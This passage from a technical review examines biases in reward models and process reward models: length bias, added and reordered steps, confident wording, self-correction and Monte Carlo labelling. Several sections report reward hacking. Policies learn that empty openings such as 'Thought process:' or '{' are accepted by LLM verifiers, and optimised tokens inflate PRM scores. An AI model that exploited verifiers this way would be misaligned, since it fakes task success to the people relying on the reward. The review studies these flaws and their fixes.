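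RM-Bench tests the effect of style more directly. The more elaborately styled response is the better one in its easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs. INF led RewardBench at the time, but its accuracy fell from 92.8% on the easy pairs to 52.4% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. GRM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 45.7%.

Shinoda and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. They ran 500 examples through a reward model and found the neurons whose activations rose or fell most consistently with each feature. They then fixed those neurons at their median values for every new response they scored. The intervention changed 1.7% of GRM's neurons and less than 0.1% of FsfairX's. Most of the neurons that tracked these features were in early layers.

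The paper's main claim is that this avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy rises on pairs where the shorter response is better and falls on pairs where the longer one is. For FsfairX, however, accuracy on pairs where the shorter response is better barely rose, from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple penalty of 0.001 points per character raised it to 85.1%, lowered accuracy on the other pairs by 1.7 percentage points, and raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 89.7%.

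The intervention did better when the team used the reward models to choose training data for other models. A Llama policy trained on data chosen by the original GRM won 47.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, or 37.5% after an adjustment for length. With the intervention, these figures rose to 50.1% and 41.9%. The penalty per character gave the best adjusted figure, 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted one to 40.2%. The penalty overcorrected, since it made GRM prefer the longer of two responses only about a quarter of the time.

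### CoLD: longer steps with the same meaning

All of these are outcome reward models. In *CoLD*, Zheng and colleagues looked for the same bias in PRMs for mathematics. They lengthened the steps of existing solutions by either writing each step twice or having a DeepSeek model reword it at greater length, with instructions to keep the number of steps and leave any mistakes in place. In a manual check of 300 reworded passages, 95.3% kept their meaning. In plots of step scores against length, the longer versions tended to score higher.

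They describe the problem with a causal graph. The text of a step determines both its length and its correctness, and both affect the PRM's score. Features such as fluency also affect the score, but the team considers them less important. The aim is to keep the effect of correctness and subtract the effect of length:

effect of content = score(actual content, actual length) − score(no correct content, actual length)

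Nobody can observe the last term, because removing a step's meaning would also change its text. The team therefore trained a small separate network, the bias estimator, to approximate it. The estimator's input is a scrambled copy of the step, in which random noise shifts each token's vocabulary number by up to five. This hides much of the meaning but keeps the length. In the main experiment, average accuracy was 61.5% with the scrambling and 59.3% without it.

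The corrected score combines the PRM's score r, the estimator's output b (squeezed between 0 and 1) and the number of tokens in the step:

corrected score = r × b − c × b − α × length

The constant c sets the strength of the correction, and α sets a length penalty. Before the length penalty, with c = 1.1, a step with r = 0.9 scores −0.10 if b is 0.5 and −0.12 if b is 0.6. These scores are no longer probabilities, but best-of-N only uses their ranking. The best α was 0.0001, which subtracts 0.01 from the score of a 100-token step.

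The full version of CoLD trains the PRM and the estimator together to predict human correctness labels from r × b. The training objective also penalises any correlation between r and length and rewards a strong correlation between b and length, so that the estimator captures the length effect. A version that needs less training leaves a finished PRM unchanged and trains only the estimator.

The table shows best-of-16 results averaged over MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. Each trace's score is its lowest step score, and length is the average for the chosen traces.

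| Source of the traces | Accuracy, original PRM | Accuracy, CoLD | Length, original PRM | Length, CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 57.9% | 61.5% | 440 | 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% | 49.3% | 445 | 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8% | 45.9% | 350 | 276 |

With the Llama traces, the length penalty alone gave 58.2% accuracy and an average length of 398. Adding the estimator raised accuracy to 60.1% and cut the average length to 315, and joint training produced the rest of the improvement. The version that needs less compute also helped a PRM from the Qwen team, raising its accuracy on the Llama traces from 59.5% to 61.7%. EurusPRM, another open model, gained 0.9 points on the Llama traces but lost 0.9 on those from MetaMath-Mistral. With traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, the full version raised accuracy on MATH500 from 89.6% to 91.6%.

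The team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a corrected PRM as the reward. It was more accurate and wrote less than a policy trained with the uncorrected PRM. A version of the PRM for several subjects improved accuracy and shortened the chosen answers in areas such as economics, biology and philosophy.

The reductions in length are less informative than they look because each set of 16 traces held eight original solutions and a lengthened copy of each. If every copy is twice as long as its original, as duplication makes it, an unbiased PRM would choose copies half the time, and its choices would average 1.5 times the length of the originals. A correction that always favoured the shorter version would then cut that average by a third, even though there was no bias to remove. The actual cuts were 41%, 31% and 21%, so under this assumption only the first exceeds what an unbiased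 PRM could show.

CoLD's accuracy gains must come from changes in how it ranks different solutions, because choosing the shorter of a solution and its copy doesn't change the answer. But the gains may not all come from removing length bias. On the MetaMath-Mistral traces, accuracy was highest with c = 0.7. If r lies between 0 and 1, as the paper defines it, a larger b then raises the score of any step with r above 0.7, which is the opposite of what the causal argument requires.

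### Why another study found almost no effect

In PRM-BiasBench, Tiwari and colleagues found that wordier steps lowered average scores by 0.01 and 0.03. These changes are small and in the opposite direction from CoLD's.

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. CoLD's plots show scores for individual steps, while PRM-BiasBench compares scores for whole traces. If lengthening raises three step scores from 0.90, 0.60 and 0.85 to 0.95, 0.60 and 0.92, the trace's score stays at 0.60 under the minimum rule but rises by 0.07 if the last step's score is used. But aggregation can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies used the minimum for a Qwen PRM, and CoLD still changed which traces that PRM chose.

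The edits also differed. Writing a whole step twice is a cruder change than adding phrases such as "in order to solve for the variable x", as GPT-4o did for PRM-BiasBench. A PRM's scores could change with repetition but not with wordy phrasing. CoLD's selection results mix the two kinds of lengthening, so they can't show whether this happens. The manual check in PRM-BiasBench may also matter, because it removed flawed edits only where the score had moved a lot, which could pull the average towards zero.

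Selecting the best of many samples can turn a tiny bias into a large one. If a longer copy always scored 0.001 higher than its original, the average change would be negligible, but best-of-N would never choose the original over its copy. This effect alone doesn't explain why the studies' results differ, because the average change in PRM-BiasBench was negative. If the changes followed a normal distribution with the reported averages and spreads, the longer version would score higher in only about 31% of comparisons for either PRM.

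But the average change in score may not show which version usually scores higher. The score is the sigmoid of the difference between the "correct" and "incorrect" logits. Raising that difference from 5 to 6 moves the score only from 0.993 to 0.998, while lowering it from 1 to 0 moves the score from 0.73 to 0.50. A version could therefore score slightly higher on many traces near the top of the scale and still have a lower average because of a few large losses. Best-of-N often chooses between traces near the top, where those small gains determine which trace it picks.

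A direct comparison would apply both kinds of lengthening to the same traces, score them with the same PRMs and report how often the longer version scores higher. The evidence so far shows that some PRMs score some kinds of lengthened steps higher, and that modest rewording hardly changes the average score from two widely used PRMs. It does not establish a general preference for long steps. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty shortened a policy's answers but made it overconfident, and they recommend testing any repair under best-of-N or training.

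### When length is real evidence

A longer answer can deserve its higher score. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect more information, and Zheng and colleagues note that very short steps often contain no valid reasoning. For example, the step "Hence x = 4" may be true but omit the argument that the reader needs. A reward model that has checked the whole argument gains nothing from also considering its length. Length may be a useful clue for a model that can't check everything, provided that it correlates with correctness.

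Longer or more formatted answers score barely higher in one large set of human labels. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) compared human labels on 594,690 steps from PRM800K with the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, a general language model prompted to judge each step. They counted steps with positive human labels as sound and all others, including neutral ones, as unsound.

| Characters in step | Number of steps | Sound, human labels | Sound, GPT-5-mini |
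|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% |
| 500–1,000 | 158 | 84.2% | 54.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 30 | 80.0% | 50.0% |

Among steps of up to 500 characters, the percentage that humans judged sound varies by less than two points with length. The few longer steps were sound less often. A regression in the same paper finds a stronger link with length. Doubling a step's length multiplies its odds of being sound by about 1.4 when other features are equal (a coefficient of 0.46 on log length). But the same table prints identical values for three other coefficients, so the raw percentages are safer evidence. They suggest that CoLD's penalty on any correlation between score and length does little harm on PRM800K, the data behind its main PRM. The penalty could do more harm where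 short steps often leave out necessary arguments.

GPT-5-mini was too strict on long steps, rating those over 200 characters as sound about 30 percentage points less often than people did. Long steps tend to come late in a trace, and GPT-5-mini was also too strict on late steps, so length may not be the cause. Either way, a correction designed for a grader that favours long steps would make GPT-5-mini's ratings worse.

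Penalising length too heavily can also lower accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues raised α to 0.1, ten extra tokens outweighed the entire range of the PRM's score. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 53.7% on the Llama traces and from 49.3% to 35.3% on the MetaMath-Mistral traces. This doesn't prove that short solutions are worse, because such a strong penalty also overrides whatever the PRM has learned about correctness.

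A more selective penalty would separate useful length from padding. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this while training a policy, using the policy's own confidence in the known correct answer. With L(k) for the log-probability of that answer after step k, and L(0) for its value before any reasoning, the value of a step is

value(k) = max(0, L(k) − highest earlier L)

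A step has positive value only if it raises the policy's confidence in the answer above every earlier level, and the training method uses these values to divide the length penalty among the steps. A long derivation therefore has a high value if it makes the answer much more likely, while a repeated step that doesn't raise confidence has no value. The method needs a known answer, and it can undervalue a step that a reader needs but that doesn't raise the policy's confidence, such as a justification for something the policy already treats as certain.

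## Do the number, order and wording of steps change the score?

A policy can reword or lengthen a step without changing the structure of the argument. It can also add steps, reorder them, or open them with words such as "clearly". *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on these last three kinds of edit.

The researchers took 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five reasoning traces for each. In half of the 5,000 traces, the same model then inserted an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. Removing unusable traces left 4,687. The researchers counted a trace as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning.

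The five PRMs have 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and the team scored each trace by averaging its step scores. As a control, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model acted as a critic and scored each whole trace 1 or 0.

### Three edits and two measures

Suppose a trace calculates a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10. The first edit adds redundant steps, such as "Let me restate: a is now defined." The second reorders the steps but never moves one ahead of a step it depends on, so the calculations of a and b can swap places, but the sum has to stay last. The third puts phrases such as "Clearly," or "By definition," in front of the steps. None of the edits is meant to affect whether the trace is correct.

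The first measure is score inflation. The inflation rate is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. The second is the loss of correlation with correctness:

loss = ρ(score before the edit, correctness) − ρ(score after the edit, correctness)

ρ is the Pearson correlation between a trace's score and its correctness, which is 1 or 0. It is 0 if the two have no linear relation and 1 if they have a perfect positive one. Adding 0.1 to every score would inflate the scores of many traces without lowering the correlation. The correlation would disappear if the scores were shuffled among the traces, although the average score would stay the same.

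The inflation rate is hard to compare across PRMs with different typical scores. It counts a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 but can never count a trace that starts at 0.92, because scores cannot exceed 1. It also ignores falls in score.

In the table, each cell gives the results for added steps, reordered steps and confident wording, in that order.

| Model | Correlation before | Loss of correlation | Inflated traces, % |
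|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 / 0.152 / 0.011 | 22.4 / 32.8 / 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 / 0.035 / 0.015 | 47.6 / 21.5 / 13.9 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 / 0.115 / 0.020 | 11.8 / 30.2 / 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 / 0.049 / 0.010 | 38.8 / 15.1 / 8.1 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 / −0.014 / 0.002 | 1.9 / 1.4 / 2.8 |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.010 / 0.014 / 0.006 | – |

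Added steps affected the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs most, while reordering affected Math-Shepherd and Skywork most. The RLHFlow PRM's scores correlated little with correctness even before the changes, which makes it look robust. The critic also lost little correlation, but it scores only 1 or 0, so its score changes only when its whole verdict flips.

### Why added steps raise a mean

Take a trace of k steps with mean score r̄, and add m steps whose own mean score is r_add. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is (k × r̄ + m × r_add) / (k + m). Subtracting r̄ gives

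change in mean = m / (k + m) × (r_add − r̄)

Adding steps raises the mean exactly when their average score is above the trace's. Trace A from the first section has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.675. Adding two restatements that each score 0.9 raises the mean to 0.75, an 11% increase, so the trace would count as inflated.

The table shows how placing the restatements before the last step, or deleting the weak third step, changes trace A's score under other rules. The geometric mean is the product's kth root, which removes the product's penalty on long traces.

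| Rule | Original | Two restatements added | Third step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mean | 0.624 | 0.705 | 0.796 |
| Product | 0.151 | 0.122 | 0.504 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Last score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Restatements can't raise the product or the minimum if the other scores stay fixed. Under the mean, however, even a perfect PRM would show inflation. Suppose a four-step trace goes wrong at step 3, and the PRM correctly gives each step a 1 if there has been no error so far and a 0 otherwise. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Two true restatements added before the error would also correctly score 1, raising the mean to 0.67. An inflation rate measured under the mean therefore combines the PRM's errors with the effect of averaging.

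A PRM could offset the effect by giving redundant steps low scores, but current ones are poor at detecting them. On the redundancy part of *PRMBench*, the Qwen PRM scored 49.0 and Math-Shepherd 44.0, compared with 80.2 for people.

In practice, the other scores do move, because an inserted restatement can change every later score. The full change in the mean is

change in mean = (total change in the original steps' scores + m × (r_add − r̄)) / (k + m)

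The theorem in *EST-PRM* leaves out the first term, and the paper reports no step scores that would separate the two, so it is unclear how much of the Qwen PRM's 47.6% comes from averaging alone. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 after Shihab and colleagues added steps, even though 22.4% of its traces were inflated. The team concludes that the restatements scored slightly below the original steps, but lower scores for the later steps would also explain the drop.

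The formula doesn't explain the loss of correlation either. If every trace gained the same proportion of new steps with the same scores, each new mean would be a fixed fraction of the old one plus a constant, and the correlation would not change. Something must have varied between traces, such as the proportion of steps added. That would fit the Qwen PRM's larger loss on GSM8K (0.108), where traces are shorter and each added step affects the mean more.

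### How much depends on the aggregation rule

Zhang and colleagues recommended using the last score, the product or the minimum, depending on the training labels. They didn't include the mean, and Tiwari and colleagues didn't use it in PRM-BiasBench either. Rewording hardly changed the scores in PRM-BiasBench, but the edits stayed within steps, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Some systems do use the mean. *TrajSelector* (2025) averages step scores to choose among reasoning models' traces. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for computer-use agents, averages step scores instead of summing them so that longer runs don't score higher just for having more steps. By the formula above, averaging still rewards adding easy steps.

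Nobody has repeated the *EST-PRM* edits under several rules. The closest comparison is *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), which tested deleted steps using seven scoring models and pools of 32 traces per question. It deleted a step from one trace in each pool, rescored the edited copy, and substituted it for another candidate. It then applied each rule to the same step scores and recorded whether the highest-scoring trace changed.

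The choice changed more often under the product than under any other rule, by an average of 9.6 percentage points over the geometric mean, 10.1 over the minimum and 12.7 over the last score. This is largely arithmetic, because deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product. But the PRMs also responded to lost content. For all seven models on both problem sets, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one.

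The rule mattered much less for the Qwen PRM. On GSM8K, deletion changed its choice in 12 of 397 cases with the product and 7 with the geometric mean. On MATH-500, the counts were 17 and 11 of 302. Neither difference is statistically significant. On unedited pools, the two rules chose different traces for 216 of 500 MATH-500 questions but produced almost the same number of right answers (372 and 369), so accuracy can hide a large effect of the rule on which trace is chosen.

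### Reordered steps and the noise theorem

Reordering adds no steps, so the formula for added steps can't explain its effects. Shihab and colleagues offer a second theorem. Write the score after the edit as the old score plus a change η. Suppose that η averages zero and is unrelated to both the old score S and correctness Y. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same, but the variance of the scores grows from σ_S² to σ_S² + σ_η². The correlation after the edit is therefore

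ρ(S + η, Y) = ρ(S, Y) × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

Adding noise with the same variance as the scores would cut the correlation by 29%. The noise would need 1.8 times the variance of the original scores to explain Math-Shepherd's fall from 0.381 to 0.229. The paper reports no variances to compare with that figure.

In the paper's plot of Math-Shepherd's scores, wrong traces tend to score higher after reordering, while correct ones mostly keep their scores. This is described in the paper as "exactly what Theorem 7 predicts", but it contradicts the theorem's assumption that the change in score is unrelated to correctness. It also reduces the covariance between score and correctness, which the theorem holds fixed, so the correlation could fall without any increase in variance.

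The RLHFlow PRM is a second counterexample. Its correlation rose from 0.100 to 0.159 with added steps and to 0.114 with reordered steps, although a positive correlation cannot rise according to the theorem. The theorem's assumptions must therefore fail for this PRM too.

Averaging a trace's scores over several valid step orders would remove much of any random error, but not a tendency for wrong traces to score higher when reordered.

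The mean may again be one reason for the drift, though the paper doesn't test this. For example, a perfect error detector might score a trace 1, 1, 0 and 0 because its third step is wrong. If the fourth step is sound and doesn't depend on the third, moving it ahead of the error changes the scores to 1, 1, 1 and 0 and raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.75. A correct trace would keep its perfect score in any valid order. Some reorderings would instead move the error earlier and lower the mean, so this explanation works only if reorderings more often move the error later.

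The reorderings were also less reliable than the other edits. Three annotators checked 500 edited traces and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with added steps and 1.1% of those with confident wording. At that rate, reordering all 5,000 traces would produce about 565 invalid edits. The team removed only 313 traces for any reason, so many invalid reorderings probably stayed in the results. A PRM would be right to lower its scores for these, but that would pull down the scores of correct traces. Math-Shepherd's scores for correct traces barely moved, so invalid edits are unlikely to explain most of its loss.

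### Three simple defences

Shihab and colleagues tried three ways to detect edited traces, all with Math-Shepherd. The best method took the lower of the PRM's score and the critic's score, and flagged a trace if that score was more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original. It caught 19% of traces with added steps and 34% of reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of unedited traces.

The second defence subtracted 0.02 per step, then made a similar comparison. It caught 13% of traces with added steps and 22% of reordered ones. The paper's text describes it as useful against added steps and useless against reordering, which doesn't match these figures.

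The third used unedited traces to set a normal range for scores, and caught nothing. The paper attributes this to edited traces staying below the top of the range. But the method, as defined in the appendix, flags only unusually low scores, so it could not catch a trace for scoring too high.

The first two defences also compare an edited trace with its original. That works in an experiment, but a policy in training produces a single trace, with no original to compare it to.

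### Confident wording and connecting words

Words of confidence had the smallest effects, and no PRM lost more than 0.020 of correlation. Math-Shepherd lost 0.011, about the same as the 0.012 it lost from neutral filler, so the confidence itself may not have mattered. *PRMBench* reports a similar result for the Qwen PRM, which scored 78.5 on errors stated with great confidence, higher than on any other kind of error. Math-Shepherd scored only 47.7 on these confident errors.

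A fixed list of phrases may miss the wording that raises scores most, so Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed traces. Adding these tokens to the end of the traces raised the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.237 to 0.954. On eight traces for new problems, the same tokens raised it from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Scores from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM rose by at most 0.07 on the new problems, and those from the Qwen PRM barely rose.

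The aggregation rule may also matter. With Skywork, the trace score was the last step's score, so text at the end could affect it directly. With Qwen, the team used the lowest step score and put the tokens before the solution. So the comparison can't show whether Qwen's resistance comes from the PRM, the aggregation rule or the position of the tokens.

### Stock openings that pass as answers

Generative verifiers can also accept a stock phrase with no solution after it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote fewer than 30 tokens per response, typically an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the verifier, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, kept rewarding it.

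These verifiers have an easier job than a PRM because they see the question, a reference answer and the response, and only have to check whether the response's final answer matches the reference. The team tested ten empty responses: a space, three punctuation marks, three English openings, and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Since none contains an answer, every acceptance is an error. The table shows acceptance rates in percent. The last two columns cover all ten responses on five sets of questions, two of which extend beyond mathematics.

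| Verifier | "Thought process:" on MATH | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 88.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.8 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| General-Verifier | 55.2 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Claude's highest acceptance rate was 57.7%, for a blank space on MATH problems. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to compare answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

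Larger verifiers weren't safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions combined low error rates with good judgement, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted more empty responses. Having the verifier write out its reasoning and taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help either. This lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

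Removing the question had a much larger effect. On MATH, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. A possible explanation is that large verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare their answer to the reference, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The last row of the table shows the team's fix. They kept only the first sentence of 20,000 GPT-4o-mini solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on this data rejected nearly all the empty responses, although none of the ten appeared in the added data. On ordinary answers, it agreed with human judges as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90.

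### Newer verifiers

The best recent verifiers rarely accept the old phrases, but some accept other empty responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds of empty response on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems but a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other responses.

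Specialised verifiers varied just as much. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of the problems, while xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without writing a critique, accepted each empty response on at most 0.4%. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports the same contrast from other work, in which simple patterns fooled generative verifiers up to 77.9% of the time but did not fool verifiers that only classify.

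The prompt can matter as much as the model. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the prompt for mathematics. Lyu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, but the model accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, so leaving out the question is not a dependable fix.

Responses that contain real reasoning but no final answer are harder to reject. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a newly trained generative verifier on such responses, which might mention the correct answer several times without giving it as the final answer. The verifier accepted 11.5% of them with an added rule-based check and 15.1% without it.

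An acceptance rate alone doesn't predict what a policy will exploit, since the policy has to write the phrase before training can reward it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates:

exposure = responses per training step × share containing the phrase × share of those accepted

In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy claimed authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the verifier accepted 61% of these claims. That gives an exposure of 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The verifier accepted 90% of another kind of empty response, a bare claim that the answer could be proved, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority. Across the 12 main runs in which a policy exploited the verifier, the first phrase it exploited always had the highest exposure, but had the highest acceptance rate in only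 six.

To get these results, the team had to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write such phrases. Before fine-tuning, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs without the phrases in the fine-tuning data showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. A weaker policy can still fool a stronger verifier, however. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy learned patterns that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 on tasks without a checkable answer.

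## How do reward models score reflection, dead ends and very long traces?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. In that trace, it may check its work, notice a mistake and recover, or try an approach and drop it. PRM training data rarely contains labelled examples of this behaviour. PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first negative step, and Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team deleted every step after the first one labelled incorrect. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also describes a PRM whose score is designed to drop at the first error and stay low.

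### One trace, three targets

Suppose a question asks for the total cost of two orders, each with 12 pens at $3 each and $5 off the order. The trace below contains a mistake but later reaches the right answer, $62. The chance of success shown for each step is the share of eight hypothetical continuations from that step that reach the right answer.

| Step | No error so far | Chance of success | No unresolved error |
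|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 3 = 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 36 − 5 = 32 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3. 2 × 32 = 64 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4. Wait, 36 − 5 is 31 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. 2 × 31 = 62 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A PRM that perfectly predicted whether a trace had been free of errors so far would reject this trace, even though its final argument is sound. A score based on the chance of success recovers at step 4, but it also gives partial credit to steps 2 and 3, which are wrong.

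The last column follows the labelling rules in *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). Under these rules, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. These labels only help if the aggregation rule allows for recovery. Taking the minimum step score would still give the trace a 0, while taking the last step's score would give it a 1.

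*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* turns the same idea into a formula. For each step, the PRM estimates a "break" probability, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a "repair" probability, that it fixes reasoning that was already spoiled:

score(t) = score(t−1) × (1 − break(t)) + (1 − score(t−1)) × repair(t)

Suppose the score is 0.98 after step 1. If step 2 has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0, the score falls to 0.10. If step 3 has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.02, the score rises slightly to 0.11. If step 4 has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.95, the score returns to 0.95. With repair fixed at 0 throughout, the score after step 4 would be 0.09. Fixing repair at 0 in training and testing lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in beam search and by 0.8 points in best-of-N.

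In the same paper, first-error labels transferred badly to a reasoning model. A PRM trained only on PRM800K raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 43.6% to 57.2%, but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, from 51.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than picking traces at random. The new PRM raised the reasoning model's accuracy to 63.3%. However, a simpler model that learned to predict the final result from every step reached 62.4%, so most of the improvement may come from outcome labels rather than the repair mechanism. The reasoning model's starting accuracy is also surprisingly low. Many of its traces may have hit a length limit before giving an answer, so part of the gain could come from choosing finished traces.

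### When a continuation repairs a bad step

Conversely, Monte Carlo labels can mark a wrong step as correct. In the pen example, six of eight continuations from step 2 reach the correct answer, $62, so the step's hard label is 1 even though its subtraction is wrong.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before counting the successes. A language model checks each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. If all six successes in the pen example openly correct the subtraction, the label changes from 1 to 0. The check could miss a continuation that uses 31 without comment, and one miss would keep the hard label at 1.

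The team compared the labels with human ones from PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-7B as both the completer and the judge, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2% and the F1 score from 52.1 to 68.5, but almost a third of the labels still differed from the human ones. The gains were smaller with completers specialised in mathematics.

Some of the remaining label errors are correct steps from which the completer failed to reach the right answer. These cases have no correction for a judge to find, so the team used the PRM's own scores. After training the PRM, they used it to rescore every step in its training data. Where a label differed from the PRM's score by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels, and repeated this process for three rounds in total, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained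 on the same 128,000 traces.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| With the check for corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| With the check and three rounds of rescoring | 57.4 | 75.9% |

One test trace contains the false claim that 481, which is 13 × 37, is prime. The PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels scored that step 0.889, compared with 0.426 after the check and 0.358 after the rescoring. The gain in choosing answers is less impressive, because a majority vote over the same eight samples was right 75.8% of the time.

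To deal with the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if a model judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of 860,000 samples remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on judge labels for the full set.

Monte Carlo labels also get less reliable as traces get longer. Yang and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Llama model, both fine-tuned to write long traces, label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The two agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower in solutions with more steps. Labelling about a million steps this way took 23,040 A100 GPU-hours. When choosing among 64 samples, a PRM trained on judge labels for the same solutions beat one trained on the Monte Carlo labels by 2.6 points with a Qwen policy and 8.2 points with a Llama policy.

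### Right answers with wrong steps

Yang and colleagues tested how existing PRMs handle recovery by collecting solutions with right answers and separating those with no errors from those with an error that was later corrected. The Qwen PRM classified 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones as correct. The figures were 93% and 59% for the Skywork PRM, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd.

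First-error labels can't fully explain these drops. Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo labels, which should favour a successful recovery, yet it had the largest drop. It accepted only 38% of the correct steps in a separate test of single steps, so it may score this style of writing badly. The Qwen PRM's 88% may be partly due to leniency. It accepted 97% of the correct steps in that test, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong.

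Researchers also disagree about how a PRM should score a solution that reaches the right answer after a wrong step. In ProcessBench, 521 of the 3,400 solutions are like this. Zhang and colleagues count a missed error as a failure. By their figures, the Qwen PRM caught about 56% of these errors, Skywork 17% and Math-Shepherd 14%.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply the opposite standard to what appear to be the same solutions, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. They call these solutions "aha" traces and count rejecting one as a failure by the reward model. PRMs did poorly on this measure, and those with 7 billion parameters did worse than those with 1.5 billion, while outcome models improved with size. By the Qwen team's standard, the larger PRMs may have been better than the smaller ones. Neither study separates traces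 that explicitly fix a mistake from those that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The latter are probably common, since most ProcessBench solutions don't come from reasoning models.

A PRM that overlooks wrong steps when the answer is right is partly working as an outcome model. Zhang and colleagues think that developers encourage this by tuning PRMs for best-of-N, which checks only the answer. As further evidence, they found that some open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, Skywork and two versions of EurusPRM, often gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. The Qwen team's own PRMs did this much less often.

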